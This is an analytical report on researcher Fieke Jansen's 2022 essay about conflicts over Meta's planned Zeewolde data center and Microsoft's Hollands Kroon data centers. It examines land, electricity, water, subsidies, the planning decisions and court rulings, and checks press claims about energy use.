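# Fieke Jansen on hyperscale data centers and local conflicts in the Netherlands

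## Who Fieke Jansen is and what her 2022 essay argues

Fieke Jansen is a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who studies what digital infrastructure takes from the places that host it, and who gets to decide. Much of her work since 2022 is about data centers, the warehouses of servers that store data and run online services. In *The politics of data centers*, Jansen (2022) examined two Dutch disputes over very large data centers and argued that the people involved were fighting over land, water and energy, and also over the power to decide.

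One dispute arose in Zeewolde, a small town in the province of Flevoland, where Facebook's parent company Meta planned to build a data center on farmland. The application, made under the name Polder Networks B.V., covered 166 hectares, according to a 2021 opinion from the Dutch commission for environmental assessment (Commissie m.e.r., *Bedrijventerrein Trekkersveld IV gemeente Zeewolde*). The other was in Hollands Kroon, a municipality in the province of North Holland, where Microsoft has data centers on the Agriport business park at Middenmeer. Residents of the surrounding polder (land reclaimed from water) objected that a large wind farm would supply Microsoft instead of households.

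### Career

Jansen worked in digital rights, the field of research and activism on privacy, surveillance and the power of technology companies, before turning to data centers. She first worked at two nonprofits, setting up the Digital Defenders Partnership at Hivos and leading a program on the politics of data at Tactical Tech, according to PublicSpaces' conference biography *Fieke Jansen*. She became interested in the environmental side of AI during a Mozilla fellowship in 2019.

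In *Data-driven policing*, her doctoral thesis at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, Jansen (2022) examined how European police forces score people for risk and identify them by their faces and other bodily features. She interviewed fifty-six experts, police practitioners and members of civic groups, and sat in on police and civic meetings. In her writing on data centers, as in the thesis, she treats a technology as a "site of struggle", a place where people contest what is just, and asks whose voices count. In the thesis she coined the term "politics of injustice" for the unspoken ranking of voices in debates about police power.

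She finished the thesis in January 2022, while she was a fellow of the Green Web Foundation, which works toward an internet free of fossil fuels. At the start of the fellowship, she had said in an interview for the foundation's *Open Green Web Syllabus Update* that people with technical skills dominate the debate and should begin by listening. She also objected to treating the state as a neutral lawmaker, since governments invest in technology and use it themselves. She hoped to learn from people who had fought industrial policy in energy and agriculture. The dispute over data centers and wind turbines on Dutch farmland fit these interests well.

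The essay was secondary to Jansen's fellowship project, which she describes in *Framing the climate crisis as a core digital rights issue*. The project was aimed at the foundations that fund digital rights work. It produced a scoping study and seven issue briefs, all by other organizations, and a meeting of funders. The essay appeared in a blog series in which fellows reflect on what they are learning.

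After a further research post at Cardiff, on data and labor, Jansen founded the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam with Niels ten Oever and Maxigas Dunajcsik. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Critical Infrastructure Lab* gives 2023 as the founding year. The Internet Society Foundation, one of the lab's funders, describes its research in *The critical infrastructure lab* as covering geopolitics, technical standards and the environment. The environmental research includes conflicts over data centers' use of water, energy and land. Jansen's position has hardened since her 2022 essay, which did not propose a halt to new large data centers. In July 2026, Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026), including Jansen, called for such a halt across Europe in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*.

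### Hyperscale data centers and the electricity grid

The Netherlands has several hundred data centers of very different sizes. The largest, which usually serve a single technology company, are called "hyperscale". Under Dutch national rules, a data center is hyperscale if it has more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 megawatts or more. The minister Mona Keijzer stressed to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that both conditions must hold, so a building with a 100-megawatt connection and 6 hectares of floor is not hyperscale. Jansen uses the term "mega data center" in her essay instead of "hyperscale", and her argument does not depend on the legal definition.

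Two units of electricity come up constantly in these disputes, and people confuse them. The megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A site's connection capacity, in megawatts, is the most it may draw. The terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount a site uses over a period, usually a year. Energy is average power multiplied by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that constantly drew its full permitted 70 MW would use 70 × 8,760 = 613,200 megawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours, so this is about 0.61 TWh. If the same site drew half its permitted power on average, it would use about 0.31 TWh. Anyone who compares a data center's connection capacity with a city's yearly consumption is therefore assuming, whether they state it or not, that the site uses a certain share of that capacity.

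Grid congestion is a shortage of capacity, measured in megawatts. Cables and transformers can carry only so much power at once, and when customers have claimed all of that capacity, new or larger connections must wait. A region can produce plenty of wind power over a year and still have no room on the network for a school or a factory. The Dutch Data Center Association named the availability of power as the greatest obstacle to its sector's growth, according to *Datacenters als sleutel voor digitale groei en energietransitie*, Dutch IT Channel's account of the association's 2026 annual report.

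Jansen says companies build data centers in the Netherlands because of its political stability, its position as a node in the internet, its growing supply of renewable energy and a government that welcomes multinationals. Agriport, which sells the land in Hollands Kroon, makes a more practical case, advertising a substation, three underground high-voltage lines, a nearby 300 MW wind farm, land prices well below Amsterdam's and a half-hour drive to the city. Jansen starts with the few people who live there, while Agriport's sales text mentions the low population density, which is supposed to mean less impact on how people live.

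### The climate pledges

Her essay opens with the climate statements that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple published in 2019. Jansen writes that they were under pressure from politicians worried about their market power, from their own employees and from the wildfires near Silicon Valley. The companies promised to become carbon neutral, recycle rare metals and handle water more responsibly, and some set up funds for technology that would cut emissions. Citing the Financial Times, she says these four companies and Facebook together used more than 45 TWh a year, about as much as New Zealand. By the arithmetic above, that is a constant draw of roughly 5,100 MW.

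Jansen asks whose harms the pledges address. In her view, companies that talk about energy, materials and water have already defined the climate problem as one of resources and waste. The pledges covered none of the other harms their employees had raised, which were donations to politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change, the spread of climate disinformation on social media, and work that helps oil and gas companies extract more. She concludes that without attention to root causes the companies are "at best mitigating some harms and most likely greenwashing extractive practices".

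More specifically, Jansen criticizes offsetting, in which a company pays for a project elsewhere that reduces or stores carbon, such as tree planting, and subtracts the result from its own emissions. She calls this outsourcing responsibility, because the core business can carry on unchanged. She cites a report by the NewClimate Institute, a research organization, which found the net-zero strategies of 25 large companies insufficient and heavily dependent on offsets and green energy. She names Amazon, Apple and Google from the report, but not Meta or Microsoft, the two companies in the Dutch disputes. This part of the essay therefore supports a general suspicion of the industry but provides little evidence about either of those two companies.

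Jansen leaves the connection between tree planting and Zeewolde mostly implicit. An offset changes a company's carbon accounts but doesn't reduce the farmland, cables or cooling water that a particular building needs. A company that has promised to run on renewable electricity will look for places with wind farms, and people who live among the turbines may find that the company has claimed the electricity to meet a pledge made in California. The point about renewable electricity seems to me the stronger of the two, and it holds even if the pledge is sincere.

 

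### The justice lens

Jansen draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to examine the pledges from the other side. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young (2011) criticizes the habit of reducing social justice to distribution, or who gets how much. She starts with the complaints of social movements, including those about how decisions get made. Bellon (2008), in *Introduction, Iris Marion Young*, quotes Young's view that thinking about right and wrong "arises from hearing a cry of suffering or distress".

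Jansen covers this in a single paragraph of the essay and gives her reasoning in her thesis. She starts there with John Rawls, who sought principles for assigning rights and sharing benefits and burdens, and who thought that people with different ideas of justice could still agree on fair institutions. She sides with critics who reply that institutions reflect the power of those who built them. She takes from Nancy Fraser the observation that people disagree about what justice concerns, who may claim it and which body should settle the claim. She takes from Young the method of listening first to those who live under a structure of power. In the essay she compresses all this and credits Young with the point that no single ideal theory exists, which she drew mainly from Fraser in the thesis. The difference matters little, since Young also rejects ideal theories.

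Someone who thinks only about distribution would ask whether a town receives enough jobs and tax revenue for the land it gives up to a data center. Under Young's approach, a resident can also object to how the town made the decision, even if the deal is a good one.

The lens is less helpful when the people affected by a data center disagree. They include the farmer who sells the land and the councillor who hopes for jobs, and Jansen offers no rule for weighing their claims against those of the neighbors. She could fairly answer that companies and ministries already have ways to make themselves heard. That is a reason to seek out the neighbors' views, but it doesn't show that the neighbors are right.

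### Two struggles

Jansen hears two conflicts in what opponents of the two projects say, one over resources and one over governance. She writes that the resource conflict in the Netherlands is mainly about land and energy. Her example of a conflict over water is from Los Lunas, New Mexico, where Meta wanted to expand. Polder residents put up with the noise, lights and spoiled horizon as more and more wind turbines were built. They had heard that the turbines would power hundreds of thousands of homes, and they felt cheated when the customer turned out to be a data center. Jansen blames the design of the subsidies, because the state helps fund wind farms but lets their owners choose whom to supply. She considers this an old pattern of "privatizing gains and socializing losses".

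Her first finding, which concerns resources, is in some tension with her opening criticism that technology companies reduce the climate problem to resources. The two can be reconciled, because the companies ask how much they consume and how cleanly, while the residents ask why the electricity goes to a data center at all. An efficient building on certified wind power could meet every 2019 pledge without addressing the residents' complaint.

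That complaint leads to the conflict over governance. Residents and civic groups felt ignored in land-use plans, and Jansen contends that the chance to influence the outcome had passed long before the public heard of the projects. She faults the national government for leaving municipalities to decide matters of national importance while one of its own agencies helped Facebook find a site. She also suspects a broader weakness, which is that politicians want both more technology and more control over the technology industry. In her last paragraph, she grants that the government's new nine-month building freeze might help some residents but says it fixes none of these problems.

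### Date and evidence

The essay is dated 7 March 2022. The page also shows 12 July 2023, probably the date of a later edit, but the latest event in the text is the freeze of 16 February 2022. Jansen was therefore writing within three weeks of that decision, while the Zeewolde plan was still active. The essay appears to be her only published comment from that period on Zeewolde or Hollands Kroon. A brief search of the Dutch press found no interview or article in which she discusses either site.

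Jansen is open about relying on clippings from local newspapers, blogs, and statements by groups that organized against the data centers. These are good evidence of what opponents objected to and how they put it, and a reasonable starting point for a method that begins with listening, but they don't show how many residents shared the objections. The people who campaign against a project are also not the same group as the people it affects, and Jansen tends to treat the campaigners as representing everyone. She quotes no resident directly, and her sources are a less direct way of listening than the fifty-six interviews behind her thesis.

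Other researchers drew on more sources than Jansen did. Rathenau Instituut's *Making better decisions about data centres*, a study prompted by the Zeewolde plan, uses council records, parliamentary debates, policy documents and press coverage, along with background interviews with experts and stakeholders. Julia Rone of the University of Cambridge studied why councillors and citizen groups in North Holland mobilized against data centers. According to CRASSH, a research center at the university, she found that they demanded more democratic decisions about digital infrastructure. Her work is evidence that the complaint about governance was real and not just Jansen's reading of a few press articles.

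The essay's factual claims need more caution than the grievances it describes. Jansen repeats press reports that Meta's data center would use twice as much energy as Amsterdam and that Microsoft would be the sole customer of a large wind farm. She gives no calculation for either claim and doesn't say whether the Amsterdam comparison refers to households or the whole city.

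## The conflict over land, electricity and water

Of the two press claims that Jansen repeats, the comparison with Amsterdam is wrong for the city as a whole but roughly right for its households. The other claim, that Microsoft was the wind farm's only customer, was probably wrong when she wrote it, but Microsoft's oldest site in Hollands Kroon now uses almost as much electricity in a year as the wind farm is expected to produce.

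### Zeewolde

CoStar's *How a Small Dutch Town Stood Up to Meta* reports that Meta's plan covered 166 hectares of farmland. Meta had acquired about half of it before giving up, and still needed about 80 hectares that belonged to the state. By comparison, all the data centers in Hollands Kroon took up about 60 hectares in late 2020, when Datacenter Forum reported that the municipality expected the total to reach 230 hectares.

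Datacenter Forum put the planned consumption in Zeewolde at almost 1.4 TWh a year, the output of more than eighty large wind turbines. Some press reports gave 1.38 GWh, a thousand times less, which is almost certainly an error for 1.38 TWh. CoStar equates the data center's consumption with that of 460,000 households. That works out to a realistic 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per household a year if the total is 1.38 TWh, but only 3 kWh if it is 1.38 GWh. In *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands' electricity*, the national statistics office, CBS, equates 5,100 GWh with the consumption of nearly 2 million households, or about 2,600 kWh each.

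The household figure was also misreported. DutchNews.nl's *Small Dutch town Zeewolde backs massive Facebook data centre* replaced the households with a city of 460,000 people, although most households have more than one member.

If 1.38 TWh is twice what Amsterdam uses, Amsterdam uses 0.69 TWh. A search found no official figure for the city or its households. Van Veen and von Witzleben (2026) of the think tank Leitmotiv provide the best substitute in *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?*, where they equate 7.7 TWh with almost nine times the yearly consumption of all Amsterdam households. That implies about 0.86 TWh for the households, so Meta's data center would have used about 1.6 times as much electricity as they do. The whole city must use more than its households, because it also has offices, shops, trams and many data centers, so the claim cannot be true of the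 whole city. If "energy" includes the gas that heats homes, the ratio is even lower.

The comparison probably began as one with Amsterdam's households and later lost the word "households". A similar omission seems to have happened in 2026, when *Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* (Gore-Langton, 2026) repeated a report by the newspaper NRC that a 78 MW campus for Microsoft in Amsterdam will use as much electricity as the whole city. Even at full power all year, the campus would use only 0.68 TWh (78 MW × 8,760 hours). Both comparisons imply nearly the same figure for "Amsterdam", and reporters may be relying on a household estimate somewhat lower than Leitmotiv's. On that estimate, Jansen's "twice" would be correct for households.

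Opponents of the Zeewolde plan could have made their case without the exaggeration. According to CBS, all Dutch data centers used about 3.7 TWh of electricity in 2021, the year the plan became public. The site would have increased that total by more than a third.

### The wind farm in Hollands Kroon

Jansen's claim about Microsoft matches a 2017 announcement. In *Gebroken beloftes* ("Broken promises"), an investigation for NRC, Rengers and Houtekamer (2020) traced how the Swedish state energy company Vattenfall presented the wind farm to the public. In September 2017 Vattenfall said that 99 turbines would produce 1.3 TWh a year, for 370,000 households. Just over a month later it announced that Microsoft would take all the electricity for a new data center in the polder. But after the wind farm opened, Datacenter Forum reported that Microsoft took half.

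The figure of half fits better with what Microsoft was using. From a report by the consultancy CE Delft, Rengers and Houtekamer derived a figure of 0.43 TWh a year for the spring of 2019, only a third of the wind farm's expected output of 1.3 TWh. Consumption then grew quickly. According to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026), the oldest Microsoft site in Middenmeer used 1.17 TWh in 2025, or 90 percent of the expected output. Microsoft could now use nearly all the electricity the wind farm is expected to generate, though it may still not be the sole buyer.

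A data center's electricity consumption can fall well short of its connection capacity. In 2020 Microsoft's connection would have allowed it to use at most 2.2 TWh a year, an average of about 250 MW. Five years later, the site used a little over half of that maximum.

The subsidy, worth up to about €660 million over fifteen years, did not prevent Vattenfall from selling the electricity to a single company. Vattenfall supplies Microsoft under a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for electricity from a particular source. The turbines feed the public grid, where electricity from every source mixes, and Microsoft's servers draw on that mix like all other users. Under the contract, Microsoft pays Vattenfall and may count the wind power as its own renewable supply. Anton Hiemstra, the owner of the Agriport business park, told Rengers and Houtekamer that Microsoft's advertising of local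 wind power was pure public relations.

Vattenfall could never physically reserve the electricity for 370,000 households, and Microsoft's contract didn't cut off anyone's supply. Describing 1.3 TWh as "enough for 370,000 households" is a common way to make the amount easier to picture. But residents had good reason to hear it as a promise about who would benefit, and even after Microsoft had signed, the wind farm's website still said that the electricity was for households.

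Households and other small users also funded the subsidy for the turbines through a surcharge on their energy bills, from which large users such as Microsoft and Google were mostly exempt. Arjen Voogt, the secretary of a local party, complained that people in the polder got the turbines in front of their noses and paid the subsidy as well, while the electricity went to the Americans. The surcharge supports Jansen's accusation of "privatizing gains and socializing losses" better than anything in her essay, because it shows who paid and who didn't.

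But some of the private gains stayed in the polder. Thirty-two farmers each got about €3.3 million for selling Vattenfall their rights to build turbines. The 330 households living within roughly a kilometer of a turbine got about €100 a month. One farmer on the road where Han Lammers lives kept quiet for a long time about the row of turbines planned for his land, and when the neighbors found out, they stopped holding the street barbecue. Jansen describes a conflict between residents and companies, and leaves out the farmers who became millionaires.

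Lammers had nothing to sell, and the grid operator also told him that the wind farm and data center had filled the network, so he couldn't feed in electricity from the solar panels on his new barn. The wind farm is more likely to be the cause, because turbines compete with solar panels for room to feed electricity into the grid. A nearby data center takes electricity out, which makes it harder for others to draw more power but may even free up some room for solar.

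Microsoft responds to complaints about its consumption by saying that it pays for renewable electricity. In a fact sheet, Microsoft (2025) says it will match all its electricity use with renewable supply by 2025, using contracts with Eneco, Shell and Vattenfall in this region. The usual argument for such contracts is that a developer with a guaranteed buyer can borrow more easily, so more wind farms get built. That may well be true in general, but it is harder to show for this wind farm, which had a large subsidy and which Vattenfall had announced before it named Microsoft as the customer. The two companies may already have been negotiating when Vattenfall announced it.

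The Dutch government has become more skeptical of the argument. Monterie (2026) reports in *Datacenter op groene stroom is niet automatisch duurzaam* that Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, told parliament that data centers on renewable power are not automatically sustainable. Servers need power constantly, so conventional power plants have to fill the gaps when there is too little wind. A data center may also take renewable power that others would have used, which is close to what the residents were saying.

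Jansen adds in her Green Web Foundation essay that industrial plants reportedly received large discounts on network tariffs, the charges for transporting electricity. She doesn't name the scheme, but it was most likely the *volumecorrectieregeling* (volume correction rule), which lowered these charges for very large users with steady demand and has since ended. This discount is separate from the exemption from the subsidy surcharge. Jansen offers no evidence that Microsoft received the discount, so this claim adds little to her case against data centers in particular.

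### Water

Jansen's example of a water conflict comes from New Mexico, but Dutch residents worried about water too. In Zeewolde, the residents' group DataTruc feared that dirty cooling water would end up in the nearby canal or lake. According to CoStar, the engineering firm Arcadis, which studied the plan's impact, expected water quality to improve because the data center's wastewater would replace dirtier runoff from farms. Arcadis agreed with the residents about noise and the spoiled landscape. Meta never built the data center, so the prediction about water quality can't be tested.

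In Middenmeer, Microsoft cools its servers with outside air for most of the year. When the temperature rises above 29.4°C, it evaporates water to cool the air. Microsoft says this happens less than 5 percent of the time, or at most about 18 days a year in total. It collects some of the water as rain and buys the rest from PWN, the provincial water company. The percentage doesn't show how much water Microsoft uses, and those hours fall on the hottest days, when other demand for water is also high. Later in 2022, after Jansen's essay appeared, the regional newspaper Noordhollands Dagblad reported that Microsoft had used 84 million liters of drinking water in Middenmeer in 2021, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 to 20 million.

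Microsoft has promised to do better at its next site. In *Notitie reikwijdte en detailniveau Microsoft uitbreiding Campus West*, its consultants de Vos and Bazuin (2025) describe a system in which rain from the roofs goes to ECW, a local energy company, which stores it underground and returns it on warm days. ECW began supplying some of Microsoft's existing data centers this way in 2024. The consultants say Microsoft will use no drinking water for cooling. But they have not yet calculated how much water the new buildings will need, and are still comparing rainwater with groundwater and canal water.

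### Microsoft's expansion

Microsoft announced the new site in September 2025, after buying 50 hectares next to its newer campus in Middenmeer. It cited AI and growing demand for data storage as reasons, and its director of Dutch data centers said "we have learned our lessons" from the earlier protests, according to Techzine's *Microsoft purchases 50 hectares for Dutch data center expansion*.

De Vos and Bazuin put the plot at about 53 hectares, most of it still used for crops. Microsoft wants to build six data centers there, on top of the nine it already has in Middenmeer. The consultants cite a 2017 study that rated the loss of about 100 hectares of arable land, including this plot, as slightly negative for local farming. Henk Geerligs, a potato farmer and local vice-chairman of the farmers' organization LTO, told Datacenter Forum that this was the most fertile soil in the Netherlands.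 Both can be right, because 100 hectares of excellent land can still produce only a small share of the polder's crops.

The six buildings would have about 120 emergency generators of 3.3 MW each, which run during power failures and tests. Together they could supply 396 MW. A data center normally has more backup power than it needs, so this is a rough upper limit on the site's demand. Microsoft would need no new cable to the site, because two new substations would draw on its existing connection to the national high-voltage grid. This avoids some digging in the landscape. It also lets Microsoft expand while more than 14,000 Dutch businesses are waiting for a new or larger connection, according to NL Times.

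De Vos and Bazuin also describe a version in which three of the six buildings could do AI computing. These would cool their processors directly, with a mechanical system that depends less on water but needs more electricity, and the site would have about 30 more generators. This trade-off between two scarce resources is a good reason to discuss water and energy as parts of a single conflict, as Jansen does.

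The companies' promises about waste heat have also changed. Hollands Kroon justified its first data centers partly by saying their heat would warm local greenhouses, but Rengers and Houtekamer found that the heat, at 25 to 35°C, was too cool to be useful. Microsoft now plans to offer water at about 25°C at the edge of the new site. The consultants have found one greenhouse that could use it, taking up to 10 MW of heat.

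### Undisclosed energy use

Microsoft's energy use in Middenmeer became public only in July 2026, after Jansen had written her essay. The disclosure followed a dispute that began in January, when NRC reported that Google and Microsoft were keeping the energy use of their largest Dutch data centers secret from the government. A European directive requires operators to report it.

The government was partly to blame. In April the climate minister, Van Veldhoven, told parliament that the companies had supplied what the Dutch authorities asked for (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk*, 2026). The official forms allowed data center operators to leave out confidential business data. European rules changed during 2024 to require operators to report everything, and the authorities would keep the confidential parts from publication. The Dutch agency didn't change its instructions until the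 2026 round. Grid operators knew the figures all along but were not allowed to publish them.

Microsoft then became the first large American company to disclose its electricity use. Google still refuses because it considers the consumption of individual sites competitively sensitive, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands' electricity is used up by Microsoft's data centre*. Hendrik Rood of the consultancy Stratix believes that Google's Dutch data centers use even more than Microsoft's. In September, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports found that most Dutch data centers do not publish their environmental impact, according to Gore-Langton's *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (2026). The government agency that collects the data lists 104 data centers, while the industry association counts 186.

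### National share and forecasts

Data centers used 5 percent of Dutch electricity in 2025, up from 1.5 percent in 2017, according to CBS figures that Gore-Langton reported in November 2026. They used 5,664 GWh, 12 percent more than the year before. Microsoft's oldest site in Middenmeer accounted for about a fifth of that total.

Grid operators expect data centers' share of Dutch electricity consumption to reach around 15 percent by 2030. If total consumption stays near 116 TWh, that would be about 17 TWh, and data centers' use would have to grow by 25 percent a year, twice as fast as in 2025. Van Veldhoven doubts the forecast, citing the full grid, limits on nitrogen emissions and stricter rules on where data centers may go. Her doubts seem reasonable for 2030, but they are largely about limits on the industry's growth rather than its demand for electricity.

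Driesse, Smulders and Vermeulen (2026) of the research firm Dialogic wrote *Onderzoek naar benodigde digitale infrastructuur en rekencapaciteit in de provincie Noord-Holland* for the provincial government of North Holland. They expect the number of data centers in the province to rise from 67 in 2025 to 83 in 2030 and 92 in 2035 if current permit applications go through, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Aantal datacenters in Noord-Holland stijgt naar 92 in 2035*.

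Van Veen and von Witzleben of Leitmotiv worked with journalists from the regional broadcaster NH Nieuws after the province refused to give the journalists an overview of planned projects. They found 26 projects with a combined power demand of 1.9 gigawatts. They estimate that these would use 3.8 TWh in their first year and 7.7 TWh after five years, which is more than all Dutch data centers used in 2025. The five-year figure assumes that the sites draw 45 percent of their full power on average, which is cautious given that Microsoft's oldest site used slightly over half of its connection's capacity. The estimate also assumes that companies build everything they have planned, which is less certain on a congested grid.

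Leitmotiv's forecast is the more useful of the two for judging the strain on the grid. The number of large data centers in the Netherlands has barely changed since 2017, but their electricity use has quadrupled.

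## Who decided, and when residents could object

Jansen accuses the Netherlands Foreign Investment Agency (NFIA), part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, of helping Facebook while municipalities were left to decide. In her Green Web Foundation essay, she writes that the agency also introduced the company to the right people in the ministries and the municipality, and used political influence to get the site priority on the electricity grid. She concludes that residents learned of the plans only after the chance to influence the decision had passed.

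An agency's years of privately trying to attract a company don't quite show that residents' chance to object had passed, because the council can still refuse to rezone the land. The chance has passed only if the council has already committed itself or refusal has become too expensive. That is roughly what happened in Hollands Kroon, but in Zeewolde the opponents won even though they objected late.

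### Zeewolde: the vote and its reversal

The public could object to the Zeewolde plan earlier than most accounts suggest. In June 2020 an official notice, Gemeente Zeewolde's *Voorontwerp bestemmingsplan Trekkersveld IV* (2020), announced a preliminary zoning plan for more than 200 hectares, most of it for a data center. Anyone could comment until 21 July, but the notice didn't name a company, and few people read the official gazette.

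The residents' group DataTruc dates the news to 24 February 2021, eight months later. According to CoStar, residents then had six weeks to object and thousands of pages to read. During those six weeks, on 9 March, the municipal executive made some of the documents secret, as Gemeente Zeewolde (2024) acknowledged when it reconsidered the secrecy. The municipality had also combined the zoning plan and the permits in one procedure. According to its notice of the draft plan (Gemeente Zeewolde, 2021), this meant opponents could go to court only once, after the council had voted. Commissie m.e.r. found gaps in the environmental report and advised the municipality to fill them before deciding.

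The council approved the zoning plan on 16 December 2021 by 11 votes to 8. The local Labour and GroenLinks (green left) councillors cast the deciding votes, according to the trade magazine Computable. GroenLinks' national leader, Jesse Klaver, called their vote "extraordinarily stupid", DutchNews.nl reported. The town's planning chief expected new jobs, heat for homes and millions of euros in property taxes.

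Meta also lobbied the national government. NL Times' *Facebook's aggressive, uncompromising lobbying killed Zeewolde data center* summarizes a reconstruction by the newspaper NRC, based on interviews and hundreds of internal documents. A former official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs recalled that everything had to happen at once, or the company would withdraw its investment. The prime minister's ministry said it had found no sign that Mark Rutte was personally involved, but confirmed three contacts between its officials and the company since 2019, about speed and the company's preferred connection to the high-voltage grid.

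This supports Jansen's claim that the state helped, though "priority" on the grid may be too strong. Grid operators must treat all applicants equally and serve them in order of application, as De Jonge (2022), then minister for housing and spatial planning, told parliament. The ministry's statement shows that officials discussed how to connect Facebook, not that they moved it ahead of others in the queue. The access did Meta little good. NRC's sources said the company's insistence on special treatment turned officials against it.

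Five days after the council's vote, the Senate adopted *Motie van het lid Koffeman c.s* (Koffeman, 2021), a motion by a member of the Party for the Animals. It called a hyperscale data center in Zeewolde contrary to the public interest and asked the government to suspend sales of farmland for such projects until there was a national policy. Computable reported that only the four governing parties, which had no majority in the Senate, voted against it. In March 2022 the opposition won Zeewolde's local elections, and the Senate passed a second motion against the plan. Meta paused the project that month and abandoned it later that year.

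CoStar overstates the power of a Senate motion when it says the Senate all but killed the plan by blocking the sale of state land. The government had promised in August 2021 to sell the land if the municipality met certain sustainability conditions, and De Jonge said in June 2022 that he could not properly go back on that promise. But the state could not yet sell, because the research institute TNO had reviewed the design and found it energy-efficient for the time being but inadequate on materials, water saving and the use of roofs and walls for solar panels.

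The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled on the zoning plan on 20 September 2023. The municipality argued that the opponents no longer had anything to gain, since Meta had left. The court disagreed because another company could still have used the plan (Raad van State, 2023). It annulled the plan because the municipal council had not properly explained how it could be carried out. The state owned much of the land but was not a party to the agreement between the municipality, the province and Meta's company, Polder Networks, and nobody could be sure it would sell. The court also annulled the plan for the adjoining 35-hectare business park, because the municipal council had admitted the two parts were connected.

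DataTruc and the farmers' organization LTO Noord were among the successful appellants. The judges did not decide their other objections, so the ruling does not address noise, landscape or how the municipality had treated its residents.

Jansen wrote her essay before the elections and Meta's pause, and the outcome supports only part of her claim. Residents had indeed missed the chance to influence the project's site and size, which Meta was hardly willing to discuss even with officials, but they were still able to stop it. Their success also depended on some luck, because the state happened to own land that Meta needed. A private owner could have sold it without asking the Senate.

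### Hollands Kroon: zoning before protest

*Hoe is het begonnen?*, Gemeente Hollands Kroon's own history of its data centers, supports Jansen's argument better than anything she cites. The first rezoning, in 2008, was for a startup that wanted to exchange energy with a neighboring greenhouse and soon folded. In January 2010 the NFIA and a regional development company arrived with an international firm looking for a site. That October the council of Wieringermeer, which later became part of Hollands Kroon, opened about half of the business park to data centers. The firm was Microsoft, but its name was not known at the time of the vote.

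Under Dutch planning law, once a zoning plan allows a data center, the municipal executive must grant a building permit to any application that fits the plan. The municipality warned that a refusal could lead to damage claims of millions of euros. By late 2020, when several thousand people signed a petition against new data centers, objecting to the permit for Microsoft's next building was close to useless because the council had settled the zoning in 2016.

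The municipality had also promised, in 2016, to draw up an area plan for the whole polder. It had already given Microsoft its first permit, and it gave Google one in December 2018, while the area plan was still a draft. In June 2019 the council declined to approve the draft and asked for new talks with stakeholders and a smaller search area, but it let the executive continue to process existing projects. In April 2020 it dropped the plan, which might have taken account of residents' views, but still left room for those projects.

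One large decision still open was the rezoning of B1, Microsoft's next expansion site. The municipality had counted 105 objections to the draft plan by late 2020, but the council adopted it in 2022. Klinkenberg's *Microsoft mag datacenter bouwen op voormalige landbouwgrond nabij Hollands Kroon* describes how the residents' foundation Red de Wieringermeer ("Save the Wieringermeer") appealed to the Council of State. The foundation pointed out that the plan could be read as allowing more than 300 MW of emergency generators, which would have required an environmental impact assessment. The court agreed and upheld the appeal, but it rewrote the rule as the municipality had intended it and let the building go ahead.

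Opponents did better against projects at an earlier stage. Plans for further data centers in the municipality stalled over their impact on the landscape and the lack of public debate, according to IO+'s *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center* (2026). In both municipalities, opponents had a real chance while a public body still had to rezone or sell the land, and very little afterward. This version of Jansen's claim about timing is more precise and doesn't depend on when the newspapers found out.

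Techzine attributes the earlier protests to a lack of consultation, and in 2025 Microsoft's director of Dutch data centers promised to be "extra transparent" and work more closely with the neighbors. The council had rezoned B1 three years earlier, so the neighbors can still discuss the ponds and the solar panels, but not whether to build there.

### Local or national control

Jansen argues that the national government should decide questions of national importance. But one of its agencies had brought Microsoft to the polder and helped Facebook in Zeewolde, so it is not obvious that residents would have fared better if the national government had decided from the start.

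Julia Rone, the Cambridge researcher who studied the protests in North Holland, avoids this difficulty in *Reclaiming the power to decide over digital infrastructural projects* (2023). She argues that how power is exercised matters as well as where it lies, and that both local and national authorities can treat citizens undemocratically. She found that the biggest local concern was the lack of a democratic process, ahead of electricity and water. Her view fits the two disputes better than Jansen's does. In Zeewolde the local council approved the data center and the national Senate opposed it, while in Hollands Kroon local and national authorities both welcomed the companies.

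Rone also contends that citizens mainly wanted a say in how and where data centers are built, and did not oppose them as such. In *Pushback against energy-guzzling data centres grows*, she cites an activist from Red de Wieringermeer and a local councillor to support this. It may well be true of them, but the petition in Hollands Kroon demanded an immediate stop to building, and DataTruc opposed the Zeewolde data center itself. Rone recommends public inquiries, citizens' juries and advisory committees, partly because participation can make people more willing to accept a project. Residents who want to be able to refuse a project may find this approach less attractive.

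The Rathenau Institute, which advises on technology and society, found that financial and economic interests had an established place in decisions about data centers, while other interests had a much weaker one (Masson, van Rooijen and van Est 2022, *Beter beslissen over datacentra*, the Dutch original of its study). National policy gave municipalities too little guidance and set out no purpose for the industry's growth. Citizens and their representatives could not see how officials weighed competing interests. The institute advised the government to begin with a broad public debate about what digital infrastructure the country needs, in which citizens have at least as much input as officials and experts.

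Politicians at both ends of the political spectrum supported this advice. In June 2022, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked ministers to adopt the recommendations and accused the NFIA of recruiting companies without asking whether they were good for the country. The speaker for the far-right PVV agreed with the institute and complained that parliament was discussing how and where to build before it had discussed whether to build at all.

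### The national ban

The government chose to regulate where hyperscale data centers could be built. On 16 February 2022, De Jonge issued a preparatory decision, Staatscourant's *Voorbereidingsbesluit hyperscale datacenters* (2022), which froze new ones for nine months while he prepared permanent rules. Municipalities had to set aside any application to build one that arrived after that date. The decision cites the governing parties' view that these data centers take a disproportionate share of renewable energy for the value they add.

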